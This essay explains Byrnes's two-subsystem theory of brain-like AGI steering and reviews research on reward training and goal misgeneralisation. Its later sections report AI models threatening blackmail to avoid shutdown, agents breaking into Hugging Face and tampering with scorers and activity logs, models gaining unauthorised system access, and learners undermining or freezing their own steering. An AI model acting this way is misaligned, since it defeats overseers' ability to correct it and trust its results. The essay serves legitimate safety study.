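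Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to business logic, the programmers' term for code that spells out particular rules, such as which forms a company in Texas must attach to its tax return. One rule in the brain might produce goosebumps in the cold. Another might make an undernourished animal feel hungry, reward it for getting food, slow its growth, and reduce its fertility and sensitivity to pain. Differences between such rules would explain why similar learning machinery leads squirrels to bury nuts and people to seek status.

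The steering subsystem can also act without the learner. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird, and connects directly to a circuit for running away. This is useful when a single mistake could be fatal, but it requires the steering subsystem to have its own senses. A mouse's visual cortex may learn to represent approaching birds, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will do so, so it can't connect them to the circuit for running away. The superior colliculus, a separate and mostly innate visual area, avoids this problem. David Linden, in his book *The Accidental Mind*, treats the duplication as clumsy design, but Byrnes says he would build two sensory systems into an AI on purpose.

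### A guess that usually stands

Direct action works only for cues that genes can specify. For everything else, Byrnes proposes a large set of predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one takes in the learner's current thoughts, including plans and memories, and predicts one particular steering signal. One might predict goosebumps and another crying. The steering subsystem can then respond to the thought of an exam without having a concept of exams, because it receives a prediction of fear.

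*The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* describes the loop between a predictor and the steering subsystem. Let g be the predictor's guess and t the target that it learns from. A simple version of its learning rule has the same form as the one for the rat's light:

new g = g + η(t − g)

The steering subsystem sets the target in one of two ways:

- usually it adopts the guess as its own output, so t = g
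- when it has evidence of its own, it overrides the guess, and t is whatever value it chooses

Byrnes illustrates the loop with a story from the therapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights when he was at school. A teacher had him stand on top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about fifteen minutes, then the fear suddenly vanished, and afterwards he loved climbing ladders.

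Suppose the predictor's guess for "standing high up" is a fear of 10. At first the steering subsystem adopts this guess, so Burns feels a fear of 10 and the target is also 10. The error is zero, and he learns nothing however long he stands there. Byrnes suggests that a brainstem circuit then forces the fear to 0, because nothing has happened and alarm uses a lot of energy. This also sets the target to 0. With η at 0.2, the guess drops to 8, then to 6.4, and reaches about 1.1 after ten updates. The override calms Burns at once, and the lower guess keeps him calm on later ladders.

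Byrnes believes this reading, but admits that it feels like "speculation piled on top of speculation". It would also explain why some fears never fade. If just thinking of a spider causes strong arousal, and the steering subsystem adopts that reaction, then the arousal confirms the prediction that caused it. Someone could therefore meet thousands of garden spiders without learning that they are harmless.

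In Byrnes's account, the brain's value function is one predictor that estimates valence, meaning how good the current thought or plan is overall. Suppose someone downstairs feels cold and thinks of a sweater in the bedroom. Climbing the stairs brings no warmth, so for thirty seconds the steering subsystem has no independent evidence and uses the predictor's positive estimate, which keeps the person climbing. Once the sweater is on, the warmth provides the ground truth. If the person's thoughts change along the way, each new estimate serves as the target for the previous one, so the sweater's value gradually spreads back to the earlier steps. The value can also spread back in one step, because the plan to get the sweater stays in mind throughout.

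This is nearly the same as the prediction-error rule that gave the rat's buzzer its value. Standard reinforcement learning adds each reward to the estimate of what will follow, but in Byrnes's preferred version the reward replaces the estimate. If a stubbed toe gives a reward of −1 per second, adding values 40 seconds of pain at −40 and 20 seconds at −20, while replacing values both at −1, since the value is a guess about the next ground truth to arrive. Byrnes prefers replacing because five minutes later he wouldn't remember which pain had lasted longer. He suspects that the brain does something in between, and he doesn't think much else in his theory depends on the choice.

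The steering subsystem can also override one predictor based on the output of another. Byrnes uses this to explain why the rats suddenly wanted salt. Their valence predictor still rated the salt lever as bad, but another predictor signalled that a salty taste was coming. Because their bodies lacked sodium, the steering subsystem replaced the bad rating with a good one. On this account, the steering subsystem computes the fixed function u(predicted outcome, state of the body), using the outcome predicted by the learner.

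*New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* traces every human desire, including the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to innate rewards. On this account, hunger strikers refuse food because other drives outweigh their hunger, and the planner works out how far each drive would be satisfied. This explanation may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because whenever a planner seems to override a drive, one can always attribute the result to some other drive that nobody has identified.

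### What cell types say about the division

Several groups have mapped the whole mouse brain by sorting its neurons according to the genes they use, and they found thousands of types. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the greatest variety is in deeper regions, including the brainstem and hypothalamus. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, which Fei Chen and Evan Macosko posted in February 2026, uses Byrnes's two subsystems to explain this pattern. A learner can gain capacity by copying the same modules, much as engineers enlarge a neural network without rewriting its code, but drives and reflexes each need their own parts. Swallowing alone takes dozens of muscles contracting in sequence, coordinated with breathing so that food stays out of the airway.

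Chen and Macosko describe the contrast with a power law. If a region has N neurons and T types of neuron, then

T = cN^k

where c is a constant and the exponent k is below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem. To take two invented values, ten times as many neurons would mean 1.6 times as many types at k = 0.2, but about 16 times as many at k = 1.2. This would help explain how the human cortex could double in size compared with the chimpanzee's in only six million years, since growth of that kind required few new designs.

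The cell counts are good evidence that the deep regions contain many specialised circuits, but weaker evidence that those circuits steer a learner, because bodily functions such as swallowing also need specialised circuits, which need not produce any reward. Chen and Macosko's review also cites more direct evidence. Stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itch or nausea, and stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus in people has produced despair, shame and extreme generosity.

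Chen and Macosko's support for Byrnes isn't independent, since they credit him with the idea of the subsystems and thank him for help with the writing. The match between cell variety and his division is also imperfect, because the varied regions include the thalamus, which they don't assign to either subsystem. The steering subsystem isn't completely fixed either. Puberty, body fat and social dominance change the relative strength of an animal's drives, which they compare to updating a variable in a program rather than retraining a network.

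Byrnes divides the brain into two parts by how they work, and he thinks both are ancient. Even fruit flies have a learning centre, the mushroom body. An obvious criticism is that this division revives the "triune brain", Paul MacLean's discredited theory that evolution stacked newer, cleverer layers on top of a reptilian core. Byrnes agrees that MacLean was wrong, since the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all the supposed layers.

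Fruit flies may also blur Byrnes's line between hardwired and learned parts. The discussion under *The “short-term predictor”* considers a predictor that starts out partly hardwired and improves with experience, and gives some cells in the mushroom body as a possible example. Byrnes seems to think his main claims would still hold with such a predictor. They probably would, because the loop needs a source of ground truth that the learner can't rewrite, and starting the predictor with a useful guess doesn't remove that source.

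### When the learner outgrows its steering

The steering subsystem relies on predictions from the system it is supposed to control. In 2020 a reader of an earlier essay by Byrnes argued that this arrangement might work only while the two are fairly evenly matched. A much stronger cortex could probably deceive or get around the steering subsystem, either to gain more reward or to keep its desires from changing again.

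Byrnes agreed, writing that unless designers took great care, the learner would at some point become clever enough to undermine its steering, and whatever goals it had at that moment would become permanent.

Size alone doesn't seem to let a learner override its steering. The telencephalon, mostly the cortex and striatum, makes up 22% of a frog's brain and 87% of a human's, according to *Two subsystems*. Relative to the rest of the brain, it is about 24 times as large in humans as in frogs, yet humans still feel hunger and pain. But frogs can't alter their hypothalamus, and until recently people hardly could either. Appetite-suppressing drugs now give people a crude way to do so. An AI that could edit its own code would have a much better way, so we can learn little from the human brain about how steering would fare against a learner with that kind of access.

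The first of Byrnes's two replies to the objection was that an artificial steering system needn't be simple. Less powerful AIs could steer a more powerful learner, and they could run faster than it, run in several copies, and use tools to read its internal activity. This would make deception harder, because the steering system could inspect a plan before the learner carried it out. But steering AIs that learn would need steering too, and a clever learner might mislead them in ways that don't work on a fixed circuit.

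His second reply was to give the learner, from the start, a motivation that doesn't include wanting to undermine its steering. AI safety researchers call such an agent corrigible, meaning it wants people to remain able to correct it. Byrnes said this depended on corrigibility being "a broad basin of attraction", so that a roughly corrigible agent would help its designers fix its remaining faults and its motivation wouldn't have to be perfect at first.

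He wasn't confident in either reply. He worried in particular that an agent might learn something that changed what being corrigible meant to it, and he thought this problem might have no solution. The 2026 revision of *The technical alignment problem* still depends on the second reply and describes how the motivation could fail. In its example, an AI that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years reads a philosophy book and concludes that everything is conscious. It then has to fit its old values to its new picture of the world, and may no longer value human lives above rocks.

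Adam Marblestone is sympathetic to Byrnes's theory but expresses a similar reservation in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. He writes that even if we understood perfectly how the human brain is steered, we might still not know how to steer a superintelligence.

### Updating desires for too long, or not long enough

For the second reply to work, designers must get good desires into the learner and keep them there. Byrnes's 2025 essay *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* explains why it is hard to do both.

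Byrnes separates two kinds of learning. Someone who learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda has a new belief, while someone who tries an activity and finds it very pleasant has a new desire. An AI must keep updating its beliefs to be of much use, but designers could in principle stop updating its desires. Byrnes thinks the AI could still be very capable, because a planner can pursue the desires it already has. The loss in capability would mostly affect habits.

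If updating continues, the agent's desires come to match the reward more and more closely, including the reward's flaws. Suppose the reward is people's approval, and the agent at first dislikes coercion, giving it a value of −1. It then happens to coerce someone into approving and gets a reward of 5. With a learning rate η of 0.2, the value of coercion becomes −1 + 0.2 × (5 + 1) = 0.2, so one success makes it attractive. If the designers had set η to 0 beforehand, the value would have stayed at −1. Byrnes's own example is an AI that kidnaps people's families to force them to give it good feedback.

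More accurate learning can't solve this problem. As *The technical alignment problem* points out, a value function that predicted reward perfectly would value tampering with the reward mechanism very highly, because tampering would bring more reward. Byrnes concludes that designers have to block some updates even though they would improve the agent's predictions.

Stopping the updates has its own dangers. An agent's desires at any moment depend partly on accidents, such as which experiences came first, and freezing the desires makes the effects of those accidents permanent. Byrnes calls this the minor problem, and the major one is that the agent's concepts keep changing after its desires are frozen. Suppose designers make an AI value "human flourishing" and then freeze its desires. Sooner or later it will think of an action that fits one part of that concept but violates another, such as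 persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith.

A person facing this question can imagine the case from different angles and see how they feel, because their innate drives keep producing reactions. Byrnes doesn't think an AI without human-like drives could do the same. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. He thinks we underestimate this danger because we use "flourishing" largely as another word for "good". When we judge whether something counts as flourishing, we draw on our whole moral sense without noticing.

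One reader doubted that an AI would be so helpless. The reader argued that models like Claude Opus already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions picked up from human writing and later training. Byrnes replied that he might have been thinking about this part of his argument wrongly.

Stopping the updates at the right time may not be enough. Early stopping, a standard machine learning technique, works when a learner picks up the true pattern first and the noise later, and Byrnes doubts that desires follow this order. "Don't mislead people" is no simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", and he thinks an agent would probably learn the second one first, because people get annoyed when they catch it misleading them. In that case the first update would already be wrong. Another reader pointed out that an agent can suffer from too much and too little updating at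 the same time. It might exploit a flaw in the reward in familiar situations and have accidental goals in new ones.

The agent may also stop the updates itself. Byrnes imagines that a man leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament is offered a drug that would make him perfectly content with the world as it is. He would refuse because taking it would make his project fail. An AI could go further and change its own learning rate. This would be welcome if its desires were already good and disastrous if they weren't.

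Byrnes considers such resistance a strong default but not a certainty, since people often welcome changes in their desires and call it growing wiser. A reader replied that most people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them, so they may be a poor guide to how a much more capable agent would behave. The example of the man with the disarmament project supports the reader's point, because he resists the change out of determination to succeed.

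### Rewards that depend on thoughts

A designer could try to avoid both dangers by updating desires only in some situations. Byrnes thinks human social instincts do this, with the help of an unusual kind of reward.

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. A reward for winning at chess is behaviorist, as is nearly every other reward that researchers have given artificial agents. Such a reward can punish a lie only when someone detects it. Byrnes therefore expects it to teach a capable agent to scheme, which means to appear cooperative while looking for a chance to escape control. A reward that also depended on the agent's thoughts could respond to the plan to lie.

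People often get rewards of this kind. Someone may realise that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment and feel pleased at once, although nothing around them has changed. Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain why brains might work this way. The steering subsystem can detect a big spider in view, but it cannot directly detect one that is nearby and out of sight.

Suppose seeing the spider brings a punishment, and the thought of an unseen spider has a value of −0.8 because it resembles the sight. If the person closes their eyes, the reward is 0. With η at 0.2, ten such occasions shrink the value of the thought to about −0.09, and the person learns that closing their eyes solves the problem. But if a predictor has learned to trigger the fear reaction from the thought alone, and the steering subsystem adopts its prediction, the thought brings a real punishment. If that punishment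 is −0.8 each time, the value stays at −0.8 and the person keeps avoiding unseen spiders.

Asterisk describes songbird research that may be the best evidence that brains can compute rewards in this way. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the remembered song, so the reward depends on a comparison with something in the bird's memory. The same circuits suppress the error signal when the bird sings to a mate, which in effect pauses the updates. But learning a song is very different from caring about others, and Marblestone calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details".

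A reward that depends on thoughts can still be unsafe. Curiosity is such a reward, and a sufficiently curious AI might cover the Earth with computers to find patterns in the digits of π. Byrnes thinks such rewards are necessary but not sufficient for making an agent that learns from reward safe.

### Compassion that learns only when people are present

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to explain what compassion adds. An all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button. Pressing it would save 100,000 people from HIV but put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away to ever affect him. He presses it. Each day the offer gets worse, until on the tenth day the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses, even though no one would ever know.

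In a laboratory, an AI with a behaviorist reward might similarly break a small rule without getting caught, benefit from it, and learn to break bigger ones. Byrnes resists the same lesson about harming the aliens because thinking of their suffering causes him displeasure as real as that of stubbing his toe.

But why does that displeasure survive? The aliens may have no faces or voices, and no experience has ever punished him for harming anyone so far away. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes suggests that the brain has a learned detector for other people, which hardwired cues train. The cues include the sight of a face, the sound of a voice and certain kinds of touch. In simplified form, the detector's guess g follows two rules:

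- when the hardwired cues indicate a person, new g = g + η(t − g)
- when they don't, g stays the same

The detector keeps working when no one is there. It responds to thoughts that resemble those it learned from, such as the thought of someone in pain, and so triggers compassion for an absent friend or an imagined alien. It can't learn from their absence that they don't matter, although an ordinary predictor would, just as the person with closed eyes learned to ignore the spider.

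This is the most specific part of Byrnes's proposal for avoiding the dilemma, and the part with the least direct evidence. Asterisk cites experiments that found circuits for loneliness and for mating in the mouse hypothalamus. These findings support the idea that the steering subsystem shapes social life, but they don't show that a detector stops learning when no one is around. Such a detector would also keep its mistakes. Someone who came to dislike a group after one bad encounter, and then avoided its members, would have no chance to unlearn the dislike.

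A reader of Byrnes's essay suspected that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing Omega's button, and that the rest of us behave well largely because we depend on one another and often get caught. Byrnes said he agreed. He offers compassion as proof that a reward system can produce concern for others, but makes no claim about how common that concern is. In *Two subsystems* he mentions high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world perfectly well but seem to lack some usual social instincts. If he is right about them, compassion doesn't come with intelligence, so designers would have to build it in.

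Another reader raised a problem closer to the objection from 2020. A planner with long-term goals might treat a momentary feeling like compassion as an obstacle. It could think about its plan in terms that don't set off the detector. Or it could weaken the feeling through a kind of exposure therapy, as Burns did on his ladder.

Byrnes's detector offers some protection against the second method. Imagined exposure shouldn't weaken it, because it learns only when someone is present. To weaken it, a planner would have to arrange encounters with real people or find something that fooled the hardwired cues. The detector offers no protection against the first method, because compassion that depends on thinking about someone's suffering has no effect on a planner that avoids thinking about it.

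### Drives or culture?

The reader who defended Claude Opus also questioned whether compassion of this kind accounts for much of human morality. The reader argued that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, though many people saw slaves suffer every day, and that most people today eat meat despite the suffering it causes animals. If an innate detector produced moral concern whenever a victim was present, these victims should have triggered it.

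The reader gave more credit to culture. People start with narrow sympathies, reason about them, extend them into doctrines such as utilitarianism, and pass these on until others feel them strongly. Cooperation can also spread because it benefits those who cooperate, even if they are selfish. The reader concluded that the morality people write about is better than the morality they are born with, and would rather see the world ruled by a being with Claude Opus's morals than by a randomly chosen human.

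Byrnes answered that people absorb culture because their drives make them want to. They copy the habits and preferences of those they admire, and ignore many other people. He also thinks that every moral movement appeals to something innate, such as compassion, spite, curiosity or a sense of justice, and that none campaigns for an arbitrary goal like trees having an even number of leaves. He considers indifference to slavery and meat the default for any learner, and is puzzled instead that compassion exists at all. He accepts that cooperation can be useful, but doesn't think this would make an AI care about people if it didn't already.

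His answer explains why culture needs drives to work on, but it still leaves much to culture. If the same drives can support both slavery and its abolition, we can't predict from the drives alone which one a society will choose. Byrnes himself says the outcome is complicated and perhaps underdetermined. When someone else suggested raising an AI as we raise children, he replied that identical twins have remarkably similar personalities even when different families raise them. But he limited this to twins in the same country, and agreed that a twin of Nelson Mandela living among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, would probably have had quite different goals. Twins who grow up in the same country share most of a culture, so their similarity can't show that culture matters little.

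The disagreement affects what designers should do. If morality comes mostly from culture, an AI might acquire it from human writing, and the remaining task would be to make the AI act on it. If morality depends on drives, an AI that learns mainly from reward would first need some equivalent of those drives. Byrnes thinks today's language models are basically fine, mainly because they learn by imitating human writing. He expects learning from reward to increasingly influence their behaviour, and imitation to matter less.

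## Game players and language models trained by reward

Researchers have already studied the lasting effects of training programs with reward. A rat's reward circuits are part of its brain and work for as long as it lives, but most trained models get their reward from separate code that runs only during training. Training uses that reward to adjust the model's internal settings, which stay fixed once training ends.

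A new network with random settings also has no built-in responses, like a pigeon's peck or a chick's run towards food, unless a designer adds them.

By the standard used for Estes and Skinner's rats, a reward like this has no control over behaviour once training ends. Rats that lost sodium behaved differently the next day, before they had learned anything new. But if a programmer rewrites the reward code of a finished model, the model will behave exactly as before until someone trains it again. Its behaviour depends on what it learned during training, which may not be what the designers intended.

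### A coin that was always on the right

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration with a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and scores only by getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent practised on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps and learned to reach the coin reliably.

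The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skill but used it to pursue the wrong goal.

A player running right will hit many coins by accident, which makes it easy to misjudge how badly the agent did. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin on 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it on 55.50%, so the agent's score doesn't show that it was usually trying to get the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. On one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

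Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Their agent may have been slightly attracted to the coin, but not nearly enough to turn back for it.

They also examined what the agent had learned instead. The agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. Training used the critic's estimates to judge whether the actor's moves turned out better than expected. In 950 images from different stages of the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

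In another test, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic gave the highest value to the spot just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had been seeking that spot, it would have stopped there or come back. Instead, because it had learned to move right, it went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got that far. The actor and critic can disagree because the actor doesn't use the critic's values when it plays.

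Running right may seem too simple to count as a goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest comparing two explanations of an agent's path, that it is heading for a particular place or that it is following a fixed rule about what to do when it faces a wall or an empty square. They tried this on artificial paths in a small grid. A path to the real goal and an efficient path to the goal's old position each had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route had a probability of only 0.07. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds, so for CoinRun we have to judge from tests like the one with the wall.

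### How far this resembles sign-tracking

Another of their games is more like the case of the rats and their lever. The agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then gave the agent twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was already carrying.

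A key that regularly comes before a reward attracts the agent more than it should, as a lever that regularly comes before a pellet attracts a rat. But the rat's approach to the lever was a built-in response, and it got its pellet whatever it did. The agent had no such response and collected keys because doing so had helped it earn rewards.

The difference should show up on an omission schedule, where picking up a key would cancel the reward. Further training should soon stop the agent from collecting keys, as long as it sometimes tried leaving them alone. In the formula for the simulated pigeon, the agent's Pavlovian weight ω would be 0, and a simulated pigeon with that weight withheld its peck on more than 99% of trials. The claim about keys is a prediction from the learning rule, not an experimental result.

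Without further training, the agent's mistake is more persistent than a pigeon's. A pigeon that loses its grain has a chance to learn from the loss, but the network's weights stay fixed however often it misses the coin.

Retraining worked well in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place on 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it, and more random levels helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues placed coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent could handle coins placed anywhere in a level.

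It is surprising that 2% was enough, because an agent that ignored the coin would have lost very little. Suppose it completed every level and hit a randomly placed coin by accident 55.5% of the time, like Armstrong's crude program. Its average loss per level would be

0.02 × (1 − 0.555) × 10 ≈ 0.09 points

out of a possible 10. Even a difference of less than 1% can apparently redirect what an agent learns if it gets enough practice.

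But the designers have to know what to vary. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. It still relied on location when the cheese could appear on various squares near the corner, until that region was quite large. Another agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Colour and shape had both always gone with reward, so the reward could not determine which of them the agent would pursue, and the outcome depended on what this kind of network learns most easily.

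Armstrong and colleagues tried to fix the CoinRun failure without giving the agent any rewards on the new levels. Their company's method compares the old levels with unlabelled images from the new ones and produces two guesses about what the reward was for, the coin or the end of the level. A person chooses one, and the agent trains on it. This agent got the coin on 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued both guesses, with no help from a person, got it on 65.42%. Armstrong and colleagues describe the problem as solved, which seems too strong because the better agent still missed the coin on more than a quarter of levels. They also kept the method proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check it.

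### Teaching a language model to refuse

Language models are a harder case, partly because they have already learned a great deal when reward training begins. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores its output. The model has no innate responses, but pretraining has already shaped its predictions about how people, and AIs in stories, tend to behave.

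Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think such expectations caused some of the worst behaviour in models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In a set of fictional tests, a model acts as an agent with a strong goal and finds an unethical way to achieve it. In one test, the model learns that the company it works for plans to shut it down, and that the engineer in charge is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. In one example, the model reasoned that it had to prevent the shutdown because it could not serve its goal afterwards. A planner might resist having its desires changed for the same reason, although a model may just be continuing a dramatic story in the expected way.

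Anthropic's researchers considered whether their own reward training had encouraged the blackmail, and concluded that the training had mostly failed to cover such situations. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model did not use tools or act on its own. In situations unlike those, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. It misbehaved more when the AI in the test was not named Claude, which fits this explanation, since the safety training had been about Claude.

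Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy, which was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of it refusing similar temptations. They then compared this with other kinds of training. The table gives the average rate of harmful choices in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads.

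| Extra training | Amount of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Refusing similar temptations | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusing and explaining the ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training the model on thousands of correct refusals had surprisingly little effect. As with a game in which the coin is always on the right, the model could learn more than one lesson from these examples. It might learn not to harm people for the sake of its goal, or only to avoid a certain kind of bait. Adding reasons to the refusals may help by making the first lesson more likely.

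Training on advice is better evidence that a lesson can carry over. In those conversations a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, yet the training changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

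The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment than the models trained on the temptations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released, shows the danger of training too close to the test. It was trained on similar temptations and hardly ever chose blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such temptations.

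Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AIs that behaved well. A large enough collection cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning that targeted harmless behaviour. The researchers don't claim it would survive rewards that favoured bad behaviour.

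The documents a model is trained on first can determine what it learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on different documents about how they were supposed to behave, then gave them identical training in good behaviour. The models could end up with different values. As with the yellow line and the gem, the same training could teach different lessons, but here the researchers could influence which one a model learned.

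Despite these successes, the problem is not under control. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), written for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results on advice, since Kutasov and colleagues tried many methods that didn't carry over to find the ones that did.

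Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working on its own, retrained models to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as violating people's privacy. Results on the target tests improved for all ten, and the models did not become less capable. So retraining can correct a language model's known faults, much as it corrected the CoinRun agent. But training on refusals also improved results on its target test, and much of that improvement was narrow, so these improvements may also be narrow.

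### Agents that tried to learn how they were scored

A model that hacks its reward scores well on it, unlike the CoinRun agent, which scored badly when the coin moved. For example, a model asked to write a program may work out which answers the automatic tests expect and write those directly into the code. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to do this if its training rewards it.

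Agents may go to great lengths to satisfy a scorer, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that they did so to steal the solutions to the test.

METR (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unapproved message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

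Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings (2026), the message board originated with an agent that had decided its task was impossible by legitimate means. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat. But after reading a paper about the test, they mistakenly believed that an automatic scorer would fail any agent that had clearly cheated. They spent days trying to pass off their cheating as legitimate work, including by trying to tamper with the scorer and with records of their own actions.

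About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for passwords and computing resources they could share. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

Written reasoning is useful but not conclusive evidence of a model's motive. It may leave out what led to an action, and Lindsey reports that recent models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down. The investigators also had no access to the internal model responsible for most of the activity, so they could read what it had written but couldn't change the test to see whether it behaved differently.

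The investigation also covered only the agents' behavior and reasoning, mostly in a single week, so it can't explain where their interest in the scorer came from. Greenblatt mentions that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May. If cheating earned them rewards during training, this could have strengthened the habit, but nobody has shown that it did.

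Claude models, like OpenAI's agents, have gone too far in trying to complete a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company attributes these incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

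### Does the score become the goal?

One interpretation of behaviour like this is that reward strengthens whatever habits of thought and action led to it, and what the model pursues depends on those habits. The other is that a capable enough model works out that it is being scored and comes to pursue the score itself.

The first is Turner's view in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which defines a "reward optimizer" by the choices it makes. If it were rewarded for eating pizza, for example, a reward optimizer would reliably choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. By this definition, a model that cheats on a programming test isn't necessarily a reward optimizer. It may have learned that writing in the expected answers is how to finish such tasks.

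A simple model shows how a habit of this kind could grow. Suppose a language model approaches each task in one of two ways. Usually it does the work as intended and succeeds with probability b. With probability p, it studies how the scorer works and tries to satisfy it, which succeeds with probability a. Let h be its leaning towards the second approach, so that p = σ(h), with the same function σ as for the pigeons. If each success earns a reward of 1, the standard training rule changes h on average by

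new h = h + ηp(1 − p)(a − b)

where η is the learning rate. If p is 0, h never changes, however well studying the scorer would have paid. The reward can strengthen only what the model sometimes does. Let a be 0.9 and b be 0.5. At p = 0.01, the change is only 0.004η, but at p = 0.5 it is 0.1η, about 25 times as large. The habit would therefore spread slowly at first and then quickly. If the task is impossible by legitimate means, b is 0 and the habit grows more than twice as fast.

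Turner originally argued that a learner wouldn't know about reward early in training, so it would have no thoughts of reward for training to strengthen. People similarly come to love their friends long before they read about dopamine. This argument holds for the CoinRun agent, but not for a language model. A language model has read about rewards, scorers and cheating AIs before its reward training begins, so its p is above 0 from the start. Turner has since accepted this and considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still doesn't think ordinary training will produce it by itself.

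Critics also object that the essay covers too few kinds of agent. A note that Turner added in 2023 limits it to model-free methods, which don't use a learned model of the world. The CoinRun agent learned this way, and language models often do too. But language models can also reason about the future in words, so a trained model may be able to plan for a high score even if its training involved no planning.

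The best argument for the second view may come from the fix for CoinRun. Moving the coin around worked because it made the coin the only thing that always coincided with reward. If a language model trains on thousands of different tasks, and some of their scorers have flaws, doing the work properly usually earns reward, but satisfying the scorer always does. More variety would then make satisfying the scorer a better predictor of reward than doing any particular task properly. This resembles Byrnes's point that every history of reward is consistent with valuing the reward itself, and it would be an example of updating an agent's desires for too long.

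A model doesn't necessarily learn a lesson just because it fits the rewards perfectly. The CoinRun agent could have learned to pursue reward itself, but it learned to run to the right. This example is less reassuring the more a model already understands about scoring.

The two views predict different behaviour in new situations. If reward only strengthens habits, a model should use the kinds of shortcuts that worked in training and should not seek a higher score by other means. Models trained differently should have different habits. If a model pursues the score itself, it should look for any method that raises the score, including methods it has never used before, and it should abandon the task when the task conflicts with scoring well. It should also interfere with the scoring whenever it expects that to raise its score.

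Turner has proposed a demanding test for the second view. A model produced by ordinary reward training would have to choose higher reward over task completion more than 70% of the time, across many kinds of task. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and finding an unintended solution would not count.

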